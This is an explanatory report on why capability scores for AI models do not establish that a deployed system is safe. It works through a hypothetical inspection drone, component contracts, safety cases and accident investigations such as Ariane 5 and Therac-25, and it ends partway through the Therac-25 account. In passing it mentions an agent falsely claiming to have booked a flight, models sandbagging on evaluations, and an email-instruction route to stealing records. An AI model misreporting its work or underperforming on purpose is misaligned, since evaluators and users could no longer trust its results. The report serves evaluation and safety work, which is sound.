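# Deployment Readiness of AI Systems Beyond Capability Evaluation

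## What capability tests measure and what deployment adds

The deployment readiness of an AI system is its fitness for use on a particular platform, in a particular setting and with particular people. Readiness differs from capability. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do on set tasks under set conditions, and it usually yields a score. A readiness assessment is a structured judgement, made before use, of whether a whole system is fit for a stated use in a stated setting. It draws on capability scores but must also consider the hardware, the software around the model, the operators and the organisation responsible for them.

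Capability scores are far easier to get than evidence about deployment. Developers typically publish a table of scores with each new language model, and buyers use it to compare models. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that this practice leaves people deciding whether to deploy a system without evidence about their own workplace, where staff adapt to the system, misuse it or rely on it too much.

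### How a capability evaluation works

In a test of whether a model can repair faulty software, for example, each task has a defined input (the faulty program and a description of the fault) and a criterion of success. A model on its own only turns input into output, so the evaluator also needs a harness, which is the software that feeds the model its inputs, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its outputs. The harness gives the model a task, then runs the model's commands and returns the results until the model finishes or the budget runs out. A scoring rule then determines whether the attempt succeeded, for instance by whether the repaired program passes a set of checks. The score is the share of tasks on which the model succeeded.

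Each of these steps involves choices that are not visible in the final score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) may write that it has booked a flight when it hasn't, so a sound scoring rule checks the booking database for the reservation. A score of zero also needs checking. When a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic suspects the task before the model, because some tasks ask for a script without naming the file location that the scoring rule expects.

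A model's output also varies from one attempt to the next, so its score depends on how repeated attempts are counted. If an agent succeeds in 75% of independent attempts at a task, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends the stricter measure where users expect the agent to work every time, as they usually do after deployment.

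Evaluators also tune the prompts and settings they use to test a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide recommends tuning on roughly 70–80% of the tasks and reporting results only on the rest, so that the tuning does not inflate the score. It also recommends recording which company hosted the model, because hosts can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one host may store the model's parameters at lower numerical precision.

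A capability score therefore depends on the model and the setup used to test it, including the prompt and the harness (the software that runs the model). The essay *AI as systems not just models* argues that nobody can test a model alone, because the evaluator must at least choose how to prompt it and how to sample its answers. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, a larger difference than the 2 to 4 points that papers commonly present as a meaningful advance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models, and its index ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark of web tasks to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The low figure is uncertain (its 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.577),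 but on some benchmarks a change of harness can evidently change how models rank.

### Models, systems and surroundings

Regulators and engineers have used "model" and "system" loosely. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found about twice as many definitions of AI systems as of AI models. It proposes defining a model as trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A model cannot influence anything outside itself until someone builds a system around it.

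The difference between a model and the application built on it has mattered in court. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material.

In this report, the platform is the hardware and software that a model runs on or controls, such as a vehicle, an aircraft or a stack of servers. The setting is where people use the system, who they are, what tasks they use it for and what rules apply. The surroundings are everything outside the model that affects the outcome: the harness, platform, setting, operators and responsible organisation.

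In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) express the dependence as B = f(M, S, C), where B is the deployed system's behaviour, M the model's parameters, S the scaffolding (prompts, memory, tools and user interface) and C the context (users, kind of task and oversight). They imagine two hospitals that run an identical model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other wraps the model in software that requires the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before recommending anything. Testing M alone cannot distinguish the two systems. This thought experiment shows that such a difference can exist, but not how large it usually is. They also ran 180 conversations with three leading models and found that one set of instructions,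 meant to help users check answers, raised one model's score to the top of the scale and left another's unchanged. An evaluator therefore cannot measure the effect of some scaffolding once and add it to every model's score.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that isolating the core model from the rest of a product will become increasingly impractical, because developers often do not disclose how their products work and the components may not be cleanly separable. This is a fair objection to reporting scores as properties of a model, but it does not make those scores a substitute for testing the whole deployed system. The same paper calls end-to-end tests on the actual workflow critical.

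### An inspection drone changes its body

A hypothetical firm inspects bridges with a 6 kg drone, using a vision and navigation model that turns camera frames into steering commands. The drone completed 388 of 400 test flights without touching the structure, a score of 97%. The firm now wants to put the same model, with unchanged parameters, on a 2 kg drone with a different camera, but much else would change along with the airframe.

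| | Test flights | Planned use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Frames from the old camera, in dry daylight | Frames from a wider lens with other image processing, in most weather |
| Harness | Software written for the old flight controller | An adapted version for the new controller |
| Platform | 6 kg airframe | 2 kg airframe that gusts push around more |
| Users | The firm's own test pilots | Contract inspectors after a short course |
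| Permissions | A pilot approves each close approach | The drone approaches on its own |
| Linked systems | None | A database that schedules repairs from the images |
| Cost of an error | A scraped test wall | A drone falling onto traffic |

*CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, defines a model's capabilities as what it can reliably do "given specified inputs and conditions". The table lists the conditions that no longer hold once the model is deployed.

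Research on image recognition suggests that changing the camera can matter more than it seems. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, studied models that spot drones in thermal images. That is a different task from steering a drone, but their findings about cameras are still relevant. One of their datasets contains the same scenes filmed simultaneously by two thermal cameras, which differ enough in sensor, resolution, optics and processing that the researchers treat them as separate domains. Thermal cameras commonly compress the sensor's signal to fewer brightness levels, and many adjust the mapping frame by frame, usually by a rule that isn't documented with the data. Two cameras aimed at the same bridge therefore give the model different pixel values. Across their datasets, the composition of the training images affected performance more than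 the model's generation or size did, and good transfer from one dataset to another did not imply good transfer in the reverse direction.

The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that the performance of two older detectors dropped by 30% and 50% when researchers moved them from ground-level to aerial images. It attributes the drops to flying height and camera characteristics. The scenes and target sizes also changed, so these comparisons can't be used to estimate the effect of changing only the camera.

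What, then, does 97% tell the firm about the lighter drone? It supports these claims:

- The task is not beyond the model, since the model has done it on at least one aircraft.
- On the old drone, in conditions like those of the test, the true success rate probably lies between about 95% and 98%. (That is the ordinary 95% interval for 388 successes in 400 independent flights.)
- A very poor result on the new drone would point first to the new surroundings, because the model has not changed.

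It leaves these matters open:

- The success rate on the new drone. The interval above covers luck in the draw of test flights, and no number of extra flights on the old drone would stretch it to cover a new one.
- Whether the lighter drone can stop, hover and recover from a gust in the time that the model's commands allow.
- How the contract inspectors will react when the drone does something odd.
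- How much harm a failure would do. Twelve touches in 400 flights may be tolerable against a test wall and intolerable above a road.

### Integration hazards and their neighbours

An integration hazard is a possible harm that arises from how parts fit together or fit their setting, even when each part meets its own specification. The drone's new lens creates one. Suppose the model has learned to estimate distance from apparent size. The size of a bridge pillar in the image is proportional to the focal length of the lens divided by the distance. If the new focal length, in pixels, is 0.7 times the old, a pillar 7 m away fills as many pixels as a pillar 10 m away used to, and the model overestimates every distance by the same ratio. The software brakes when the estimated distance falls to 5 m, and the drone needs 4 m to stop. The old drone stopped with a metre to spare, but the new one begins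 to brake at a true distance of 3.5 m and hits the pillar. The lens and brakes both perform as specified, and the model returns the same estimate it would have returned for the same image in the test flights.

People easily mistake such an accident for a component failure, a lack of capability, or misuse. A cracked lens would be a component failure, because the part would not meet its own specification, and inspecting it could reveal the fault. A model that confuses pillars with shadows on any camera lacks an ability, which capability tests are designed to detect. An inspector who steers the drone up to bedroom windows is deliberately misusing it, and the remedy is access rules and enforcement. The distinction matters because each of these causes has a customary check, and a system can pass all of those checks and still have an integration hazard.

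The boundaries between these categories depend on what is in the documentation. If the model's supplier had promised correct distances with any lens, the crash would count as a component fault. If the supplier had specified one lens, whoever fitted a different one would be at fault. Integration hazards tend to arise where the documentation contains neither such a promise nor such a restriction.

Small mismatches in software setup occur even inside capability tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a coding benchmark in which two harnesses gave the agent one copy of Node.js while the scoring software used another. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy, and the scoring software then crashed. These failures lowered the model's score even though its coding ability didn't cause them.

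### The official view in 2026

Government evaluators accept that the gap exists. In February 2026, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, written by the UK's AI Security Institute as the network's coordinator, reported a consensus that evaluators should test AI systems, but no settled practice for doing so. The network's July guide covered only automated tests of models. It left out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of human users and the interpretation of results.

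A companion post of 8 July, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), covers the testing of systems. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists it among the members' own contributions, so it carries less weight than the agreed guide. The post mainly argues that a high rank on a public leaderboard does not guarantee fitness for deployment, because a model may still fail once it runs with an organisation's data, filters and search components, and in long conversations. It shows how the same tendency to invent facts can affect different products. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may send out the wrong refund.

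Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators access the system the way its users will and reproduce its tools, filters and stored memory, while isolating the test from live services. Test cases should resemble the real work, so a medical documentation system should be tested on consultation notes rather than multiple-choice questions. To set a pass mark, the institute suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable at any overall score, and otherwise comparing the system with its predecessor, human performance or similar products. It also recommends continued monitoring after launch and lists remaining gaps, including tests for particular sectors and a way to compare results between deployments.

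This advice is sensible, but all of its worked examples are software. An evaluator could apply its rule of reproducing real conditions to the lighter drone, but would need other guidance on testing braking distances or pilots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is moving in the same direction. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 announcement of a draft guide, that such evaluations cannot meet every objective. In August it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own aims. Public comment on the draft closed on 6 October, so the method has no track record yet.

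### The question and the evidence

Do capability tests catch the hazards that arise when a system meets a new platform or setting? If not, can the methods engineers and armed forces use to judge readiness fill the gap for AI? Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Theory can settle whether a guarantee about a system's parts extends to the whole. Accident reports trace in detail how tested software failed on new equipment, but each covers a single case and is written only after the harm. Engineers rate the maturity of a technology on scales such as technology readiness levels, and armed forces test in stages that end with typical users in realistic conditions. Experiments that keep the model and change its surroundings can isolate a cause, but they are somewhat artificial. Records of AI systems that passed evaluation and then failed in use are more realistic, but they rarely show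 how many similar systems ran without trouble. Hazard analyses and safety cases (written arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting) address one deployment before it begins. Audits and surveys cover the operators and institutions, about which tests of the system itself reveal very little.

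## Why good results for a model do not settle the safety of a system

A guarantee about a model extends to the whole system only if someone has also checked the surroundings that the guarantee depends on. The argument for this has four premises, none of which assumes that the model performs poorly.

### A score is an average over one set of conditions

The bridge-inspection firm's 97% is an average over 400 test flights. Write M for the model, H for the harness, P for the platform, U for the people who operate it, and x for the task and conditions of one flight. Then

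score = average of s(M, H, P, U, x) over the test flights,

where s is 1 for a flight without contact and 0 for any other. Before sending out the lighter drone, the firm would want to know something more like

expected harm = N × average of L(M, H′, P′, U′, x′) over the real flights,

where N is the number of flights and L is the loss on one flight, in money, injuries or whatever else the firm counts. The primes mark the terms that change, and only M has none. The loss L also replaces s, which counts every failure alike.

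An average also doesn't show the conditions in which failures occurred. Suppose all 12 contacts happened on 20 gusty test flights, and the other 380 flights had none. The score is still 97%, but the failure rate in gusts is 60%. If half of the real flights are gusty, the drone will touch the structure on about 30% of all flights, even with the old airframe, camera and pilots. The firm could correct for this by reporting a failure rate for each kind of weather and reweighting the rates to match real flights, but only for conditions that occurred in the test.

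*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common summary score for classifiers, rejects averages altogether as a basis for safety claims. It argues that a safety claim covers every foreseen state of the system and its environment, and that further evidence can falsify such a claim but never prove it absolutely. This standard is severe for scraped walls, since a firm may reasonably accept a low rate of them. It makes more sense for a drone above a motorway, where one bad combination of wind and traffic matters more than hundreds of uneventful flights.

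### A guarantee holds only under assumptions

Engineers who join parts from different suppliers sometimes write an assume-guarantee contract for each part. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines it as a pair (A, G), where A is the assumption about the part's inputs and G is what the part must deliver whenever A holds. If A is false, the part can do anything and still meet its contract.

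Two parts of the bridge drone might have these contracts:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model | The camera has the same focal length as in training | Distance estimates are within 5% of the truth |
| Braking software | Distance estimates are within 5%, and the drone can stop in 4 m | The drone stops before contact |

On the old drone, an error of 5% still left room to stop. The new lens makes the vision model's assumption false, which makes the braking software's assumption false too, and the drone hits the pillar even though neither part has broken its contract. Preventing this requires showing that each part's assumptions follow from the other parts' guarantees and the facts of the setting, which no test of the model alone can do.

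The same reasoning applies to software agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a contract for an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees that the agent refunds customers only within the authorised limit. The agent could pass every test of that guarantee and still issue incorrect refunds if a company connects it to an outdated policy service.

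A trained model adds a further difficulty because nobody wrote A down. The assumptions are whatever regularities in the training data the model came to rely on, and its developers may know only some of them. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) is unusually open about its system's assumptions. The drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its perception software assumes that the track looks as it did in training, and the paper warns that the system can fail if, for example, the lighting changes. Swift also trained further in a simulator that included its sensing and flight errors recorded on the actual track. The paper notes that those errors depend on the environment, platform, track and sensors, so the wins are impressive evidence about that drone on that track but may not carry over to other conditions.

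Developers can train a model to work under a wider range of conditions. *RAPTOR* (2025) tested one flight-control policy on ten real quadrotors with different motors, propellers and flight controllers, and the policy flew all ten. Some of them bobbed up and down, though, and delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation reproduced the bobbing. The quadrotors that bobbed all used a different kind of state estimator (the software that works out a drone's motion from its sensors) from the others, which a buyer comparing weights and motor types would have missed.

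Training under varied conditions also has limits. *AirDreamer* (2026) varied the simulated drone's mass by 10% in either direction, but the bridge firm plans to cut its drone's mass by two thirds. The firm could also keep training the model after the move. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), a policy at first tracked its course poorly on a 0.60 kg quadrotor, about three times as heavy as the researchers' small one, then improved within a few updates. But each update changes the model, so the firm would be flying a model it had not tested.

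### Interfaces multiply

Suppose a system has ten parts, each sound with probability 0.995. If faults are independent, all ten are sound with probability 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.95. Ten parts form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If every pair has an interface, and each interface is also sound with probability 0.995, the probability that everything is sound falls to 0.995⁵⁵, or about 0.76. Someone who inspects only the parts will therefore report a 5% chance of a fault when the chance for the whole system is 24%. With twenty parts there are 190 pairs, and the probability that everything is sound is about 0.35.

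The assumption that faults are independent is doubtful. An engineer who misreads a document can get six interfaces wrong at once, while a careful one can get all six right. When faults cluster like this, more systems have no faults at all. Without any assumption about independence, the probability that a ten-part system has no faults could lie anywhere from 0.725 (if no two faults ever occur together) to 0.995 (if they always do), so 0.76 is close to the low end. However, clustering makes backups less useful, since whatever disables the main part may disable its substitute too.

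The figure of 45 also depends on a design choice. If nine of the ten parts connect only to the tenth, there are nine interfaces and the probability is about 0.91. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of air traffic control, which divides the airspace into sectors and tightly limits the handover of aircraft between them. Other researchers had concluded from studying air traffic control that some complex, tightly linked systems run with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is safe because its design keeps the links loose. That fits the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another quickly. They still find Perrow too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds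 parts. Perrow did have good examples, such as the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Counting pairs can also understate the problem, because some hazards need three parts at once, and ten parts form 120 groups of three. In an office assistant, for example, one part might read customer records, another might accept instructions from incoming emails, and a third might send messages. An outsider would need all three to steal the records by email, so a check of each pair could find nothing wrong.

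Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version for AI agents. He models each capability as a point and adds rules such as "whoever has both u₁ and u₂ can reach f", where f is forbidden. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but together they can reach f. So checking each agent separately cannot guarantee that the pair is safe. Spera, who works for a company with a provisional patent on his methods, calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of the phenomenon. He also examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step with several joint preconditions. This shows that the structure is common, but it does not measure how often the result is harmful, since harmless tasks such as booking a trip also have joint preconditions.

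### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose the old drone completes 3,000 test flights without contact. If its true failure rate is p and the flights are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, and lower when p is higher, so the firm has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. At that rate, a fleet that makes 50,000 flights a year could still have about 50 contacts a year.

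Like the interval around the 97%, this bound applies only to the configuration that flew. The old drone's 3,000 clean flights would have been just as likely even if the lighter drone were certain to crash on its first flight. Such probabilities always refer to a stated set of conditions. *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for checking systems with learned parts, explicitly defines the probability that a system meets its contract with respect to a particular distribution of runs.

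To apply the bound to the new drone, the firm needs a further claim, for instance that the new drone fails at most ten times as often as the old one. The bound would then be 1%. The firm could justify the factor of ten with an analysis of the lens, the stopping distance and the wind. It could also justify it by flying the new drone, but then 300 clean flights would establish the same 1% bound without the other 3,000.

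### Safety as a property of the whole

Safety engineers reached a similar conclusion well before anyone deployed a language model. The engineer Nancy Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, "Safety is a system property, not a component property." She distinguishes a safe system, which avoids accidents, from a reliable part, which meets its specified requirements under given conditions. Reliable brakes, for example, won't prevent a collision if the driver brakes too late.

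Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during descent, which was normal for those legs. The onboard software interpreted the signals as touchdown and shut down the engines. The lander crashed even though the legs and the software had both met their requirements. The software's design relied on the assumption that a leg signal meant ground contact, which the design of the legs did not guarantee.

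She extends the point to people and organisations with the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which was not on its usual route. At high tide the ramp in Zeebrugge couldn't reach the upper car deck, so the crew filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. The ship then left with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep, and the captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light to check. The ferry capsized and 193 people died. A sister ship had once crossed without incident with its doors open, so a trial without incident does not prove that a system is safe.

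Conversely, a safe system can contain unreliable parts if their failures lead to a safe state. The bridge firm could fit a laser rangefinder that stops the drone at a safe distance, whatever the vision model estimates. A model score well below 97% might then be tolerable.

For AI, the best-known statement of the thesis is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), though their reason differs from Leveson's. A phishing email is usually just a persuasive email, and the malicious part is the web page it links to. The model has no access to that page, so it lacks the information to tell fraud from marketing. A developer could make it refuse every phishing request only by making it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting most defences outside the model, such as in email scanners.

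The essay is mainly about misuse and states that its argument applies less strongly to accidents. It also names exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Cullen is right about where to put safeguards, but this does not settle whether a safeguard in the model is enough for a particular deployment. For integration hazards, Leveson's argument about interactions bears on that question more directly than the argument from missing information.

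Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turn the idea into a programme of testing with three layers. They illustrate it with misinformation:

- Capability evaluation measures how often the system produces false statements.
- Human interaction evaluation examines whether people believe them, which depends on who is using the system, for what purpose, and whether the application labels its output.
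- Systemic impact evaluation looks at effects on a larger scale, such as loss of trust in the media, which depend on things like the existence of fact-checking institutions.

Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". They took much of this argument from Leveson, but their framework is for systems that generate text, images, audio and video. They use "AI system" to mean a model, possibly with filters, that is ready to build into a product. None of the framework's three layers is devoted to the product's hardware, so an evaluator who completed all three could still overlook a new lens on a drone.

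### The inability argument

Despite these problems, capability tests can support one good argument for a system's safety, which evaluators call an inability argument. If a model can't do something even when its evaluators have drawn out its abilities as fully as possible, no deployment can make it do that thing. This argument avoids the problem with averages because it uses the model's best performance across all possible settings. If the best possible harness can't get the model to break into a bank's computers, a worse one can't either. The deduction is valid, but it establishes safety only if the evaluator has found the model's best performance.

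*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what is needed to show that a model is incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes. A red team (people who try to make the system cause harm) must identify ways in which users or the AI itself could cause such outcomes, and must be about as good at this as those users and the AI. The team then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do before it could carry out any of these plans. The model must fail the tasks even after fine-tuning (further training aimed at them), and there must be good reason to think that fine-tuning brings out such abilities. The model must also remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even if someone modifies it.

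*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from cybersecurity. The feared outcome is that a model lets someone without security training find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in the trade could. The proxy tasks for this ability are contests in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Evaluators first need to know how well laypeople and apprentices do without the model. They then test the model, both as an agent and as an assistant to people, and compare the results. The paper acknowledges that some steps in its argument are assumptions without evidence, including the claim that it lists every important reason why a test might understate a model's ability.

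Tools and harnesses are the strongest challenge to this argument. Goemans and colleagues note that a web browser, agent software or fine-tuning can dramatically improve a model's performance. They therefore want evaluators to keep improving the setup until further work yields little, to watch public leaderboards for new techniques, and to set the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin. The margin helps if later improvements are modest, but it may not help against a government with private training data or a technique invented later.

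A tool can also supply an ability the model lacks. A model that can't pick a lock may be able to operate a machine that can. Spera's two agents pose the same problem less obviously, because each would pass an inability test on its own. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim that a system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Taken literally, this covers use with tools that don't exist yet. A defensible claim would be limited to specified tools and other agents, and would no longer apply once someone adds another.

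An evaluator who sees no success in 300 attempts can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%. If the rate is 1%, a user who also makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator must therefore make more attempts than the most persistent user, or explain why each failure was not just bad luck. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of this, but evaluators have to reassess this for each new model.

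Even conclusive evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability rules out only the harms that require that capability. A model can also cause harm because it lacks a skill, as when the bridge drone hits the pillar because its model can't judge distances through the new lens. A low score is reassuring on a test of cyberattack ability, but a low steering score is a reason to keep the drone on the ground. A developer could lower the cyberattack score by making the model worse at everything, but that would also make the drone hit pillars more often.

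More capable models may well need fewer assumptions about their surroundings. The *RAPTOR* policy can infer how powerful a drone's motors are for its weight from how the drone responds to commands, and a better vision model might notice that a familiar object looks too small and correct for the lens. Capability reduces integration hazards in this way, but the firm can learn how much it reduces them on a given drone only by flying that drone.

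### Hazards that a capability test can rule out

In principle, a capability test can rule out a hazard that requires the model to supply an ability it lacks. This holds only if the evaluator searched for that ability at least as hard as any user will, with every tool users can be expected to have, and only until the model or the tools change. The same kind of search could rule out output that is harmful in itself, such as the images that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an exception. A test can also disqualify a model. If the vision model fails on the aircraft and camera the firm plans to use, the firm needs no further study to decide against deploying it.

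Passing a test does not rule out hazards that arise in conditions the test did not cover, whether the model causes them by using an ability it has or by lacking one it needs. Examples include the misjudged pillar, the refund based on an outdated policy service, and the well-written phishing email.

Testing a model can resolve only part of a safety concern. Suppose a drone photographs a bridge to find needed repairs, and people who live nearby fear that it will identify them. If evaluators show that the drone's vision model can't tell one face from another, even after fine-tuning, they have ruled out identification by the model. But the images still go to a repair database, where another program could identify the people in them.

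## Accident reports on tested software and new platforms

Theory shows that software can work on one platform and fail on another even when every part meets its specification. Accident investigations show how software that had been tested many times failed, sometimes tracing the failure to a single line of code. The important facts in each case are what engineers had tested, what was new, how the failure unfolded, and which test would have revealed it. The three older cases involve conventional software rather than trained models, but their investigators published far more than the makers of today's autonomous aircraft and boats have.

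### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a guidance unit adopted from Ariane 4 with practically the same design and software.

The unit measures the rocket's movements with gyroscopes and accelerometers and sends the results to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 4 had flown with the same type of unit without this failure. The unit had also passed environmental tests under harsher conditions than Ariane 5 was expected to produce. Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other broke.

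The new element was the trajectory, since Ariane 5 accelerates hard at the start and gains horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. This mattered because the guidance unit still ran an alignment function after lift-off, when it no longer had any purpose. The function works out which way is down and which way is north while the rocket stands still before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Engineers had asked for this more than ten years earlier because, if a countdown stopped in its final seconds, the launch crew would otherwise have to repeat the normal alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more, and might miss a short launch window. The crew used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

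One result of the alignment function, the horizontal bias, depends on horizontal speed. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that holds only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. To illustrate with invented figures, a value that peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 might reach 50,000 on a rocket that gains horizontal speed five times as fast, and the conversion would then fail. On the day of the launch, events ran as follows, with times counted from the command to ignite the main engine:

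| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The guidance units enter flight mode, and the alignment function starts its last 50 seconds |
| About +7 s | The rocket lifts off, and the alignment function stops producing meaningful results |
| +36.7 s | The horizontal bias exceeds the 16-bit limit in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| About 0.05 s later | The active unit shuts down for the same reason and sends diagnostic data, which the main computer reads as flight data |
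| Immediately afterwards | The main computer swivels the nozzles to correct a deviation that has not occurred |
| +39 s | The rocket, now at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, breaks up and destroys itself as designed |
| +47 s | The alignment function would have ended |

The programmers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these variables were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data, and the project's partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

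The shutdown was also deliberate. The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any software exception, because the designers expected faults to be random hardware failures, after which the second unit could take over. But the second unit ran the same software on the same trajectory, so it had already hit the same exception and stopped.

Engineers missed two chances to find the problem. The supplier could have fed the guidance unit simulated accelerometer signals for the planned Ariane 5 flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that this test would have exposed the failure. The second chance came when engineers simulated many complete flights using much of the real equipment, but they replaced the guidance units with software simulations.

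The engineers had planned to include the real navigation units in the simulation but dropped the idea in 1992. They considered the units fully qualified already, and the test signals would have been too imprecise to check navigation accuracy. Real units also couldn't simulate their own failures, and they ran on a 1-millisecond cycle while the simulator ran on a 6-millisecond one. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate qualification, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for Ariane 5. It thought the project should have accepted a less accurate simulation in order to test the units as part of the whole system.

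The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Investigators recovered both units near the launch pad and read their memories. They then reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the actual trajectory.

The flaw behind the Ariane 5 failure is harder to classify. The board formally blamed "specification and design errors in the software", and the unprotected conversion had been present on Ariane 4 too. But the supplier had followed its specification, including the instruction to shut down, and the flaw was harmless on Ariane 4's trajectory, which supports calling it an integration hazard. The assumption about horizontal speed was correct when the partners agreed on it, but it was so deeply buried in the documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it.

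To address such hidden assumptions, the board recommended that reviewers list what code assumes about the values it receives and check those assumptions against the equipment's limits. It also recommended that suppliers declare the operating restrictions of every mission-critical device. In its response, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency accepted all the board's recommendations and promised to simulate real trajectories on the guidance unit's electronics.

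### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. AECL had installed only eleven of the machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, correspondence and government records.

The software had evolved from that of an earlier machine, the Therac-6, and borrowed routines from another, the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

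The Therac-25 relied on this software much more heavily for safety. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation and independent circuits that monitored the beam, and AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

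In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She had done this many times, so she quickly moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and continued. As Leveson and Turner explain, one part of the software had already read the first entry and set the beam for X-rays. Another part read the correction and positioned the machine's turntable for electrons. Nothing in the software appears to have checked that the two agreed. The machine stopped with an unexplained error code and displayed a dose that was far too low, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same keystrokes led to a second patient's fatal injury.

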